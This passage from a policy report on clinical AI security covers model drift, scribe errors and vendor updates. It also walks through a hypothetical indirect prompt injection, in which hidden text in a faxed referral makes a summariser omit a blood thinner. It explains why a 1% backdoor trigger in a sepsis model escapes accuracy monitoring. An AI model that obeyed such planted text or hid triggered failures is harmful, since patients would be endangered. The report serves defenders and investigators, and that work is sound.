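| Examinations scored 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
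|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 |
| Cancers found between screenings (200) | 90 | 89 |
| False alarms by human readers (3,071) | 774 | 963 |
| All examinations (117,709) | 11,963 | 12,605 |

The newer version was better overall, but 11 cancers found at screening lost their top score. In three of those cases, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Among cancers found between screenings, the number with the top score barely changed because 24 lost it and 23 gained it. A hospital that compared only the totals would miss that the update changed the risk band for nearly a quarter of these cancers.

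Larsen and colleagues knew which version produced each score, so their study shows what an update can change, but not how often vendors fail to announce one. A hospital that didn't know about the update might attribute different scores to a change in its patients or staff. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that AI features can arrive through automatic updates, without a purchase that would prompt a review.

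Some vendors test for such changes. Abridge says it compares its scribe with previous versions, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). But Raj Ratwani, a researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health, told the same outlet that no federal safeguard exists to vet scribes, so American hospitals have to rely on vendors' tests or run their own.

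### One model behind several products

A foundation model is a large general model on which vendors build products. A hospital might buy an AI scribe, a chatbot and a decision aid from three companies without knowing that all three products use the same foundation model. If the model's provider released a faulty version or went offline, all three could fail together.

Indirect evidence comes from *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, which tested two scribes on simulated consultations with 20 interpreter errors. One scribe copied 11 errors into its notes and the other copied 12. Of the 10 errors in translating what patients said, the first copied eight and the second copied all 10, so a doctor who compared their notes would have found a disagreement over only two of those errors.

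This doesn't show that the scribes shared a model, because both may have relied on the interpreter. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* likewise found omissions in all six products it compared, which could reflect the difficulty of the task. But the results are a reason for caution about Abtahi and colleagues' proposal to detect problems by comparing several vendors' models, because products from different companies can agree and still be wrong.

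### Can staff catch errors and work without the tool?

The Davis physicians typically changed 9% of the words in a draft and left 143 of 960 notes unedited. Such light editing doesn't prove they were careless, since 68% of the rated drafts raised no concerns. However, individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, so a hospital can't assume that everyone reviews notes the same way. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered their scribe safe only if someone examined every note.

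Evidence on skill loss comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. Differences in patients or season could explain some of the drop, because the study wasn't randomised.

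A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use. The endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 30.0% after it was removed. But the AI hadn't improved the experienced endoscopists' results, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also couldn't rule out a modest decline in that group. Whether AI weakens skills probably depends on how much people use it and for how long.

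### Do these failures belong in security guidance?

One reason to include failures without an attacker is that they can look like tampering. HSCC lists degraded accuracy as a sign of ordinary model failure, and gradually degrading accuracy for some patients as a possible sign of data poisoning. Statistical tests may help tell the two apart, but both could trigger the same first alarm. Staff should therefore save the model and its logs before retraining it, since retraining may destroy evidence of an attack.

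Security controls also depend on people noticing bad output. If radiologists stop reading the X-rays that an AI calls normal, the hospital can no longer compare their reports with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays so that the hospital can still make the comparison.

An attacker could take advantage of these failures. If a scribe often leaves out drugs, an omission caused by an attacker is unlikely to arouse suspicion. Ransomware would do more harm if it forced staff back to manual work that they no longer did well. These scenarios are plausible, but the studies above recorded no such incidents.

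The argument for keeping these failures out of security guidance is that they are matters of clinical safety and quality. Security staff aren't qualified to judge whether an 11% recall rate is dangerous, and the remedy may be to reset a threshold or call patients back. If a hospital classifies drift as a cybersecurity problem, its patient safety committee may assume someone else is dealing with it. HSCC's limited coverage of clinical safety partly supports this view.

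Security guidance should cover these failures, because otherwise nobody would check for tampering. Including them could blur responsibility, so clinical leaders and security staff should divide the work. Clinical leaders should set acceptable error rates and decide when to stop using a tool. Security staff should keep version records, investigate possible tampering and make sure vendors report changes. Until they know the cause of a failure, one named person should lead the response.

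### How HSCC's requirements compare with the cases

HSCC recommends a limited pilot, such as a silent run, after a significant update if the system's risk level warrants it. A silent run revealed the problem in London, but that was a first installation. HSCC's chapter on the AI lifecycle lists several checks to make before launch, including tests on representative data, comparison with human experts and trials of the clinical workflow, but it doesn't mention a silent run. A change of scanner might not count as an AI update, although it can have the same effect. HSCC's drift monitoring should eventually detect the change, but the hospital may already be using the results by then. HSCC could also recommend a silent run for first installations and major equipment changes.

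HSCC tells hospitals to compare the new version with the old one after an update and stop if any measure gets materially worse. That could miss the cancers that lost their top score in Norway, since the main accuracy measures improved. Few hospitals could find such cases alone. At the Norwegian rates, 5,000 examinations would include about 31 cancers found at screening, and fewer than one would be expected to lose its top score. Vendors or national screening programmes would have to compare the versions and publish the cases whose scores changed.

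Hospitals also need to know about updates in advance. HSCC's third-party guide recommends advance notice of changes, and its governance guide recommends it for material model updates. But the governance guide allows notice "within 30 days" when a vendor changes its foundation model provider. A vendor could read this as permission to replace the model behind a scribe and tell the hospital a month later. HSCC should require advance notice of both model updates and provider changes.

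The guide's AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components, includes the foundation model and its version. HSCC requests this list only for High and Critical systems, so a scribe rated Medium could be exempt. Yet HSCC also tells hospitals to record which foundation model each application uses and to plan for related systems failing together. Hospitals can't do this unless vendors identify the model, so vendors should disclose its name, version and provider for Medium systems too.

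Every clinical AI system needs a manual fallback, and HSCC says hospitals must test it at least once a year in a discussion exercise or live drill. Staff must also demonstrate competence, and HSCC specifically warns about lost skills. But a discussion exercise would not reveal a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22%, so for tasks like this, hospitals would need to measure how well staff work without the AI.

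HSCC relies heavily on clinician review to catch errors in AI-drafted notes, but some evidently get through. Hospitals could measure the problem with a pilot like the one at Davis, where entering a note's ratings into the survey form took a median of 38 seconds.

### The five tests without an attacker

With no attacker, the second test asks how often the triggering condition arises.

| Test | Drift | Errors in AI-drafted notes | Unannounced update | Shared-model failure |
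|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on current systems | Yes, at working screening sites | Yes, in real patients' records | Partly, since the study compared known versions | Not shown |
| How often the trigger arises | Often, as equipment and software change | At any consultation | Updates are regular, but the share that vendors don't announce is unknown | Unknown |
| Serious harm could pass the human check | Yes, if nobody rereads the scans | Yes | Plausible | Plausible |
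| Shared weakness | Yes | Yes, across many vendors | Probably | Yes, if products use the same model |
| Control exists | Yes, through silent runs and monitoring | Partly, through pilots and review | Yes, through notice, testing and rollback | Partly, through component lists and fallback |

Drift justifies a revision because it passes all five tests and HSCC's wording could allow a hospital to skip the silent run that would catch it. Errors in notes are just as well documented, but they mainly call for clinical leaders to measure them and decide what rate is acceptable. The evidence on unannounced updates and shared models is weaker, but HSCC could still correct the notice period and extend the component list now, because both changes require only information that vendors should already have.

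## How are new patterns found and confirmed?

Most known attacks on clinical AI come from laboratory experiments, while drift and errors in AI-drafted notes were found in working hospitals. To confirm a new pattern, someone has to reproduce it, find its cause and check whether other hospitals have the same problem, and no single source provides all of that evidence.

Eight sources matter most. One of them, Health-ISAC, is a membership organisation through which hospitals and their suppliers warn each other about cyber threats.

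| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet | Attacks the testers didn't think of |
| Vulnerability disclosure | Flaws that outside researchers report to a vendor | Weaknesses that don't belong to one product |
| Monitoring | Large changes in accuracy or use | Rare or targeted failures |
| Clinician reports | Errors that matter in real care | Errors that read well, or that staff correct without reporting |
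| FDA device reports | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices | Software that isn't a device, and gradual changes |
| Health-ISAC alerts | Threats that a member has recognised | Incidents that nobody recognised as attacks |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques that work against AI | How often attackers use them on hospitals |
| AI Incident Database | Publicly documented harm and near harm | Private incidents and errors that staff caught in time |

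### What a clean test result proves

The Health Sector Coordinating Council lets hospitals with few resources rely mainly on a vendor's red-team report, as long as they add their own tests of prompt injection and local connections. The local tests matter because the vendor has probably never seen the hospital's fax software.

Many published tests do not reflect hospital conditions well. In a 2026 review of 33 studies of how robust medical AI is, only a third of the studies clearly mimicked plausible clinical scenarios.

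Even a realistic test can't prove that a system never fails. Suppose a red team runs 300 independent tests on a summariser and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting the chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{300}=1\%$$

If a team runs a set of tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the limit is about 1%, so a hospital that produces 500 summaries a day could still get five bad ones daily. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 tests without a failure.

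The rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble ordinary use. Thirty rewordings of each of ten letters don't make 300 independent tests, because a model that handles one wording correctly will probably handle similar ones. The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. If one wording in 100 makes the summariser fail, an attacker can search for it and then use it every time.

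### How large a fall in accuracy a hospital can detect

HSCC's template for an incident playbook includes a sepsis model whose sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients it flags, falls from 0.85 to 0.60. Monitoring would reveal this quickly. The number of sepsis cases a hospital needs in each period, before and after the change, is roughly:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

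Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the sensitivities before and after. The constants are for a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall to 0.60, $n$ is about 47. A hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients a year would see that many patients in two and a half weeks, but doctors would also have to identify the ones the model missed.

If a backdoor makes the model miss the 1% of sepsis patients whose records contain a trigger, sensitivity falls only to 0.85 × 0.99 = 0.8415, and $n$ rises to about 28,300. The same hospital would need 28 years of data from before the change and another 28 from after it. Even if it knew the original sensitivity exactly, it would need about 14,000 cases. Each year, the model would miss eight or nine patients it would otherwise have flagged.

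Thirty hospitals of this size could together collect enough cases in about a year for each period, but only if the backdoor affected 1% of patients at every hospital. If the attacker used the trigger at only one hospital, data from the other 29 would hide the effect.

Once someone suspects a particular trigger, a few tests may be enough to confirm it. Staff can take ten records that the model normally flags, add the trigger to copies of them and run both sets. If the model flags all ten originals and none of the copies, the trigger caused the difference. Accuracy monitoring is a good way to detect a broken model, but hospitals need some other reason to suspect a backdoor before they can find it.

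Under HSCC's template, the hospital decides how large a drop should trigger an alarm. With 83 sepsis cases a month, chance alone typically moves the measured sensitivity by about four percentage points, so a limit of one point would often cause false alarms, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Hospitals should therefore choose the limit and the measurement period together.

### From one complaint to a shared alert

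In a hypothetical case, a specialist is about to book a lung biopsy when a pharmacist asks why nobody has stopped the patient's blood thinner. The AI summary didn't mention the drug. The specialist opens the faxed referral, finds the drug listed there and reports the omission.

HSCC recommends giving clinicians an easy way to report bad AI output, separate from ordinary IT support, and having a qualified person grade each report by severity. Otherwise, a technician might see that the software is running normally and close the ticket. HSCC also suggests tracking how often clinicians override the AI, but that wouldn't reveal this error, because the summary made no recommendation about the blood thinner for the specialist to override.

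The investigators save the faxed page, the text the software extracted from it, the summary and the model's version number. HSCC advises hospitals to keep every model version they deploy, along with its settings and prompt templates, so they can reconstruct its behaviour. A hospital can't do this for a model that runs on the vendor's computers, so its contract should require the vendor to keep old versions available for testing.

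The referral contains an odd paragraph about how to format summaries. To test whether it caused the omission, the investigators write a similar letter about an invented patient and run it through the summariser 20 times with the paragraph and 20 times without. They need repeated runs because, as HSCC notes, a language model can give different answers to the same question. They should also send the letter by fax, as the original was. If the drug disappears in 17 runs with the paragraph and one without, the paragraph is almost certainly responsible. If it disappears in three runs of each, the summariser probably has an ordinary fault.

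Next, they search the hospital's other referrals for similar text. They need to establish which patients the problem may have affected, which clinical decisions relied on the output, and over what period. HSCC calls this the "blast radius". They also send the test letter to the vendor and to several other hospitals, which doesn't raise a privacy problem because the patient doesn't exist. If the attack works at another hospital with the same product, the fault probably isn't in the first hospital's settings. If it also works on another vendor's product, the weakness is more general, or both products may use the same foundation model.

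The hospital can then send an alert through Health-ISAC. The alert should name the affected products and versions, describe how to recognise a suspicious letter, and recommend checking summaries against the originals. It shouldn't include the paragraph's wording, which other attackers could reuse.

The hospital also has to decide when to send the alert. Waiting for results from other sites leaves those sites unprotected, but a false alarm wastes their time and may make them slower to act on the next alert. A reasonable compromise is to send a short notice, marked as unconfirmed, once the hospital has reproduced the fault, and to update it when the other sites' results arrive.

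HSCC tells hospitals to notify affected vendors, but a hospital could follow its lists for detecting and reviewing AI incidents without ever warning other hospitals. The list of outside sources for detecting incidents includes MITRE ATLAS, OWASP, vendors and CISA, but not Health-ISAC. The list of topics for the review after an incident doesn't include warning other hospitals. HSCC could fix this by adding the missing item to each list.

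### Under-reporting and delay

The law probably wouldn't have required the hospital to report that the summary left out the blood thinner. HIPAA requires notice when someone exposes patients' information, and the omission exposed none. The FDA's device reporting rules wouldn't apply if the summariser isn't a medical device.

Even for a device, the FDA requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but they have to learn of it first. Because the pharmacist's question prevented any injury, the hospital would not have had to report anything. Drift also fits these rules poorly, because a report normally describes one event. One missed cancer doesn't show that a classifier has become less accurate, since even a good classifier misses some.

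Confirmed cases can be far fewer than actual ones, so having no confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. Suppose attackers alter 200 summaries. If clinicians notice one in five and report a quarter of those, and investigators reproduce half of the reports, only five cases will be confirmed. These proportions are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for clinical AI.

Vulnerability disclosure avoids some of these losses, because a researcher who finds a flaw already knows what caused it. Researchers usually tell the vendor privately and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish. HSCC's questionnaire for vendors of systems rated Medium or higher asks for their disclosure policy. Disclosure is harder when a weakness affects many products. A researcher who finds that the same hidden text defeats five summarisers has to coordinate with five vendors, and perhaps with the provider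 of a shared model. If everyone waits for the slowest vendor, hospitals using the other four products get their warning late.

Delays can be long even after an incident, as in the MONAI Label and Medicare portal cases. The 2026 entries in AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, include one flaw reported in September 2024 and another reported in March 2025.

Rahi and colleagues calculated that five documented campaigns of conventional hacking lasted an average of 517 days, ranging from 61 to 731 days. A campaign can have several victims, so intruders may have spent less time in any one network. The sample is also very small.

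HSCC wants vendors to notify hospitals of a compromised model or poisoned data without unreasonable delay, and within 72 hours where the law or a contract requires notice. This could help hospitals respond sooner once a vendor discovers a problem, but it doesn't shorten the time before discovery, which may be most of the delay.

### How databases classify a laboratory attack

Incident databases differ on whether a successful experimental attack counts as an incident. The Korean study of prompt injection against medical chatbots is a useful test case because its attacks worked but its patients were simulated.

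The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database's founders took inspiration partly from the CVE programme, and human editors maintain the records. Under the database's current rules, an incident is an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm, while an issue is a hazard that hasn't yet led to a known event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) classifies a paper that shows a theoretical attack on a type of model as an issue. Proof-of-concept attacks don't normally count as incidents unless they cause harm or near harm outside the test.

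In March 2026, the database's page for Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), a news article about the Korean study, showed no associated incident. By contrast, the page for Fortune's *‘Could it kill someone?’* (2026), about a woman accused of two murders after asking ChatGPT about mixing drugs and alcohol, links to an incident. The Korean study therefore appears to be filed as an issue, as the database's rules imply, although the page doesn't use that label.

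The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that reached the opposite result. OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026) labels the Korean study an "AI Incident" because the experiments demonstrated harm. But the study demonstrated only unsafe advice, since no patient took the dangerous drugs. An AI system wrote the explanation for the label, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view. An earlier entry, OECD's *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted* (2025), classes a warning about language models in radiology as a "hazard" because nobody had yet suffered harm, and the same reasoning would have made the Korean study a hazard.

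Anyone who counts incidents to estimate how often AI harms patients should leave the Korean study out, but a hospital looking for new attacks should read it. AVID's categories suit that second purpose better, because they grade the strength of the evidence:

- *Issue:* a qualitative finding from one example or a handful.
- *Advisory:* a qualitative finding from several incidents.
- *Measurement:* a quantitative result with data and a metric.
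- *Detection:* a measurement that passes a critical threshold or a statistical test.

The Korean study has data and a success rate, so it would count at least as a measurement. AVID uses "issue" to mean that the evidence is thin, whereas an issue in the AI Incident Database can have strong evidence but no victim.

The AI Incident Database's rules also exclude some events that hospitals need to track. Model errors that stay in a private draft and have no consequences don't normally qualify, so the database would leave out a scribe's mistake that a doctor corrects before signing. A near harm can qualify if something independent of the system prevented the injury, but not if a built-in safeguard worked as intended. The pharmacist's question about the blood thinner might count as independent. If the specialist had caught the omission during a required review of the summary, an editor could reasonably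 decide that the safeguard had worked and exclude the event.

These exclusions make sense for a public record of harm, which would otherwise fill up with routine software errors. Hospitals should keep their own count of errors that staff catch, because a rising count can provide a warning before a patient gets hurt.

### What past attacks on hospitals can predict

Researchers also look for new patterns by studying how attackers have behaved. Rahi and colleagues assembled 1,214 records, dated 2017 to 2024, of particular attackers or malware using particular techniques. The records cover 333 techniques and 44 threat entities that had targeted healthcare: 25 groups, 14 malware families and five campaigns. The techniques come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking methods, which is separate from ATLAS.

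Rahi and colleagues inferred the study's threat model for clinical AI from the conventional records, not from observed attacks on clinical AI. They matched each hacking technique to the ATLAS catalogue and then to parts of a hospital's AI, such as its training data or its model supply chain. MITRE publishes only 33 links between the two catalogues. Rahi and colleagues matched the other techniques, at least 300 of the 333, by the attacker's broad goal, and they acknowledge that these matches are weaker than MITRE's.

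One of the paper's conclusions depends heavily on inference. The paper singles out the model supply chain for attention, partly because many of the attackers (given as 14 in one place and 16 in another) had obtained ready-made hacking tools. MITRE links that technique to one in ATLAS, but obtaining a hacking tool is very different from distributing a tampered medical model, and the records don't show that any of these attackers distributed one.

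The study's trends also call for caution. Its dates reflect roughly when MITRE documented an attacker, not when the attacker first used a technique. Techniques for getting into a network fell from 9% of the records to zero over the period, though attackers still have to get in. Rahi and colleagues accept that missing incident reports could explain the fall, and they still give high priority to detecting break-ins through public-facing applications. They also give inconsistent figures for techniques for avoiding detection, first 15% to 20% of the records throughout the period and later more than a quarter.

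The threat model is still useful for deciding which conventional defences also protect AI. For example, 12 of the 44 entities used valid accounts, which can let an intruder log in without any special software. Better detection of stolen accounts would also protect the image archive that supplies a classifier's scans. Rahi and colleagues identify 42 techniques as immediate priorities, and free detection rules exist for 12 of them. A hospital has good reason to install those rules now, but it can't use the records to estimate how likely an attack on its clinical AI is.

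## How does guidance get revised, and how quickly should it be?

Health-ISAC could warn hospitals about a malicious referral letter within days. The Health Sector Coordinating Council took about 20 months to produce its governance guide, which gives no date for its own revision.

Revising guidance quickly burdens hospitals and vendors, because every new requirement makes work for them. HSCC can limit this burden by publishing warnings and corrections quickly but changing its requirements no more than once a year.

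### From an alert to a law

Hospitals can learn of a new threat through five kinds of document. The periods below are measured from different events, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Route | Example | Time taken | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | CISA's listing of the MONAI Label flaw | 3 days after the CVE record | Binding on federal agencies, a warning to hospitals |
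| Catalogue entry | MITRE's additions to ATLAS in late 2025 | Releases about a month apart | None |
| Revised list or annex | OWASP's 2026 list for language models | About 20 months after the previous edition | Voluntary |
| Full guide | HSCC's governance guide | About 20 months after HSCC formed its AI task group | Voluntary |
| Binding rule | Section 524B | 8 years after FDA's first guidance on the subject | Law |

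An alert can be issued quickly because it can describe one problem and one remedy, but staff who join the hospital next year may never see it. A catalogue entry gives security teams a common name for an attack but doesn't require anyone to act. A guide can assign the work to someone, and regulators can enforce a law.

The latest revision of OWASP's ten-entry list took about as long to produce as HSCC's guide, which has 87 pages according to TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance*. A short annex won't be quick to revise unless someone is assigned to revise it.

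### What prompted earlier revisions

OWASP first released its Top 10 list for LLM applications in 2023 (Real Python, *OWASP LLM Top 10*). Early the next year, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, hoped to have a new version by the summer (Malware News, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*). That version, the 2025 edition, came out on 17 November 2024 (TrustThink, *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, 2025). The current edition is dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026).

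The evidence behind the list has improved. Wilson says the 2025 edition captured what practitioners were seeing, while for 2026 the project tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Excessive agency, giving an AI system too much freedom or access, rose from eighth on the original list to sixth in the 2025 edition and third in 2026. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity works on agent security, says expert opinion and the incident records agree most clearly on this risk.

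Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's ranking despite few recorded incidents. Invicti, a security company, reports that OWASP attributes the low count mainly to a "defense effect", in which precautions stop attacks before they become incidents. That may be right, but the count could also be low because victims fail to recognise the attacks. The incident data can't show which explanation is correct, so the top ranking still depends on expert judgement.

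MITRE and Microsoft launched ATLAS in 2020, according to Inside Cybersecurity. A later update on generative AI drew on cases from 2023 that users or security researchers discovered. MITRE explains that in one case, a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation history.

MITRE added the first techniques aimed specifically at AI agents to ATLAS in October 2025, with help from Zenity. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques in that release, which also introduced the maturity labels. A month later there were 84, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE then studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and used them to identify techniques that attackers rely on, according to Sundar's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (2026).

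MITRE can add an attack technique to its catalogue before the technique has had a victim. Most of the agent techniques it created in autumn 2025 are labelled "demonstrated" in the catalogue data from MITRE (2026), while stealing data through an agent's tools is already labelled "realized". But the catalogue can also lag behind research. In March 2026 MITRE created an entry on finding exploitable chains of software calls in agents, citing a paper from 2023.

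FDA has moved more slowly, and both laws and attacks have prompted its revisions. In 2014 it finished its first guidance on cybersecurity in applications to sell devices, and in 2016 it finished its guidance for devices already on sale. It drafted a replacement for the 2014 guidance in 2018, redrafted it in 2022, and finished it in September 2023. FDA cited the WannaCry ransomware, which had by then disrupted hospitals around the world, and serious flaws that researchers had found in software components shared by many devices.

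Congress had meanwhile passed section 524B in December 2022. FDA's June 2025 revision explained how to comply with that section, and its February 2026 revision aligned the guidance with new quality rules based on ISO 13485, so neither was a response to a new kind of attack on AI.

### HSCC's review clauses

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide has several review clauses, but they cover a hospital's own policies and systems. Under its policy template, the hospital's AI committee must review the policy at least annually, and the hospital reassesses each AI system on a schedule, with "event-driven reassessment as needed". The template doesn't define an event, so one hospital might reassess its summariser after reading about an attack elsewhere, and another only after an attack on its own system.

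HSCC's reassessment schedule needs a correction because it probably doesn't match what HSCC intended. It calls for annual reassessment of systems in the Critical and Moderate tiers and "biannual" reassessment of those in the High tier. If "biannual" means twice a year, hospitals must reassess High systems more often than Critical ones, and if it means every two years, they may reassess High systems less often than Moderate ones.

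Any 72-hour notice of a compromised model goes to the hospital, which uses what it learns to update its own policies. HSCC doesn't ask the hospital to share those lessons with the guide's authors, so one hospital could fix its policy while others kept following the same flawed advice.

HSCC names no threat in the governance guide that would trigger a revision of the guide. A hospital that reviewed its policy in January 2027 and again in January 2028 could compare it with the same May 2026 text both times and conclude that the policy was up to date. HSCC uses the phrase "this document and version" in the guide, which suggests that it expects later versions. TechTarget reports that HSCC's task group also plans to publish more AI guidance, but a new document on another subject wouldn't correct this one.

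A table in HSCC's guide went out of date within nine weeks. HSCC released the guide on 1 June, with the table matching its controls to OWASP's 2025 list, and OWASP published a new edition of the list on 3 August. Only prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure kept their numbers. HSCC's table still lists excessive agency as LLM06, for example. The recommended controls remain useful, but a security team that compares the two documents by number will match eight of the ten risks wrongly.

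Although the later OWASP list didn't exist yet, HSCC could have planned for a new edition, because OWASP had already replaced the list once.

### The blank ATLAS references

HSCC's threat-model template lists eight threats and leaves the ATLAS reference blank for three of them: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and excessive agency.

Suitable entries for prompt injection existed before May 2026. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* numbers the technique AML.T0051 and defines it as crafting malicious prompts that make a language model act in unintended ways. Vectra AI's guide to the catalogue listed the technique's direct and indirect forms by April 2026, so HSCC could have filled in both blanks.

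Another entry, AML.T0093, "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application", matches the faxed referral more closely. MITRE created it on 29 October 2025 to cover malicious text that an attacker sends into an organisation through an ordinary channel for an AI system to read later. MITRE's examples include email, shared documents and text that software extracts from images, which is how a fax enters a hospital's record system.

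The blank for excessive agency is easier to defend, because ATLAS describes what attackers do and excessive agency is a weakness in a system's setup. An agent with too many permissions can also cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. HSCC could still have listed related entries, such as AML.T0086 (stealing data through an agent's tools), which MITRE created on 30 September 2025.

These blanks do limited harm because HSCC describes injection through faxes elsewhere in the guide and lists controls against it, but a team that worked only from the template could miss the ATLAS material. The guide has other small errors that could mislead readers. HSCC's requirements for Critical agents refer to a formal threat model in Appendix N, but the template is in Appendix M. One passage cites section 524B as part of HIPAA, although a later passage correctly describes it as a law on devices.

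HSCC could correct all of this in an afternoon without giving any hospital a new duty, so it shouldn't wait for a new edition.

### Attackers who use AI

The MONAI Label attackers' AI agents needed about 11 minutes, which is too little time for anyone to revise guidance or even send an alert. A hospital under such an attack depends on the controls it already has. That is a reason to put basic protections, such as logins and limited permissions, into guidance before anyone sees a particular attack.

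AI also affects which attacks are realistic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed real AI-enabled attacks and reported patterns that challenge the habit of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or range of techniques. HSCC might reasonably have set aside an attack in 2025 because it needed a specialist. If an amateur can now carry out the same attack with an AI agent, that decision is out of date. HSCC should therefore recheck the attacks it has set aside as well as consider new ones.

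The Coalition for Health AI is trying to publish faster than HSCC did. Its security work group has less than five months, from August to the end of 2026, to produce its playbooks. The group was meeting every other week and still writing them on 8 September, according to DHI's *CHAI launches work group to write healthcare cybersecurity playbooks* (2026). One playbook will explain how security chiefs can use AI tools, and another will explain where they should concentrate their defences. Some members may get early access to new models, which could let them find problems before attackers get them.

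Some of the coalition's advice may conflict with HSCC's. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, gives the example of a partly or fully autonomous agent that responds to an intrusion within milliseconds. HSCC wants more than one person to authorise high-impact uses of the control that disables an AI system's access. People can't approve a response that quickly, so a hospital would have to authorise certain responses in advance and decide which clinical systems the agent must never disconnect.

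### The cost of frequent revision

HSCC already asks less of small hospitals, which can use a shorter vendor questionnaire and have a part-time liaison coordinate AI governance. Frequent revision could still overwhelm them.

Suppose a small hospital has ten AI systems and a liaison who works on them for half a day a week. After each revision of the guide, she spends two hours per system checking the vendor's answers and the contract against the new wording. Four revisions a year would take 80 hours, or 20 of her 52 half-days, while one revision would take five half-days. These figures are invented, but the work grows with the number of systems and the number of revisions, whether or not a revision improves patient safety.

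The coalition says it shares this concern. Randy Arvay, Duke Health's security chief and a leader of the work group, told DHI that the playbooks shouldn't recommend huge spending. Anderson said that writing only for experts at well-resourced hospitals would be a failure.

Contracts change more slowly than policies because a hospital may have to wait until renewal to add a clause. That is a reason to avoid changing the sample clauses every few months, but also to correct a bad one promptly. HSCC's sample contract includes the 30-day notice period for supply-chain changes, so every hospital that signs it may receive late notice for years.

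For device makers, a new security requirement can mean redesigning the product, testing it again and sometimes returning to FDA. A predetermined change control plan can reduce the delay. HSCC explains that FDA can authorise such a plan in advance, which lets the maker update its AI model in specified, validated ways. This suits foreseeable changes such as retraining on new scans, but the plan is less likely to include a defence against an unforeseen attack.

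Each hospital then has to check the result. HSCC recommends retesting performance, fairness, explainability and safety after a material update, using data that represent current patients. If HSCC suddenly required a new input filter, every vendor would have to build and test one, and every customer would have to test the updated product. The filter might also do harm, as Lee, Jang and Choi found with two of the models they tested.

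Slow revision also does harm, but the harm is harder to see. If a hospital buys an unsafe summariser because the guide was vague, nobody records the late revision as the cause. HSCC should therefore compare the work a change would create with the number of hospitals that would buy or install affected products before the next edition.

### A dated annex

One proposal is to keep stable principles in the guide and put changing threats in a dated annex. OWASP's recent changes support this. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in its ranking, but it still makes sense to give agents few permissions and require approval for serious actions. HSCC could have updated its OWASP table without changing either principle.

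HSCC's guide is already partly organised this way, since its threat template and detailed OWASP table are appendices. But the main text also goes through OWASP's 2025 list by number. HSCC would have to move that passage into the annex, or the guide would contain two versions of the list after the first update.

Updating an annex won't fix a principle in the main guide that is too vague. HSCC lets hospitals approve some agents' actions by category, and another example of a hijacked agent wouldn't explain what a category is. The main guide therefore needs its own revision schedule. HSCC should publish a new edition each year if any requirement needs to change, so that hospitals can compare their policies with it at their annual reviews.

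The annex could also become a way to add requirements every few months, which would bring back the burden it was meant to avoid. HSCC could prevent this by limiting the annex to threats, examples, suggested tests and corrections, and leaving any new "Must" for the yearly edition. In an emergency, HSCC could issue a temporary requirement that lapses unless the next edition includes it.

Each annex entry should give the date, the strength of the evidence and the existing control that applies. MITRE's maturity labels would work for rating the evidence if HSCC also named the ATLAS release they came from. Each entry would be more useful if it also included a test. MITRE (2026) has been developing code that reproduces prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and lets the tester choose the model. It plans to release the code publicly, and a hospital or vendor could then adapt it to clinical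 documents.

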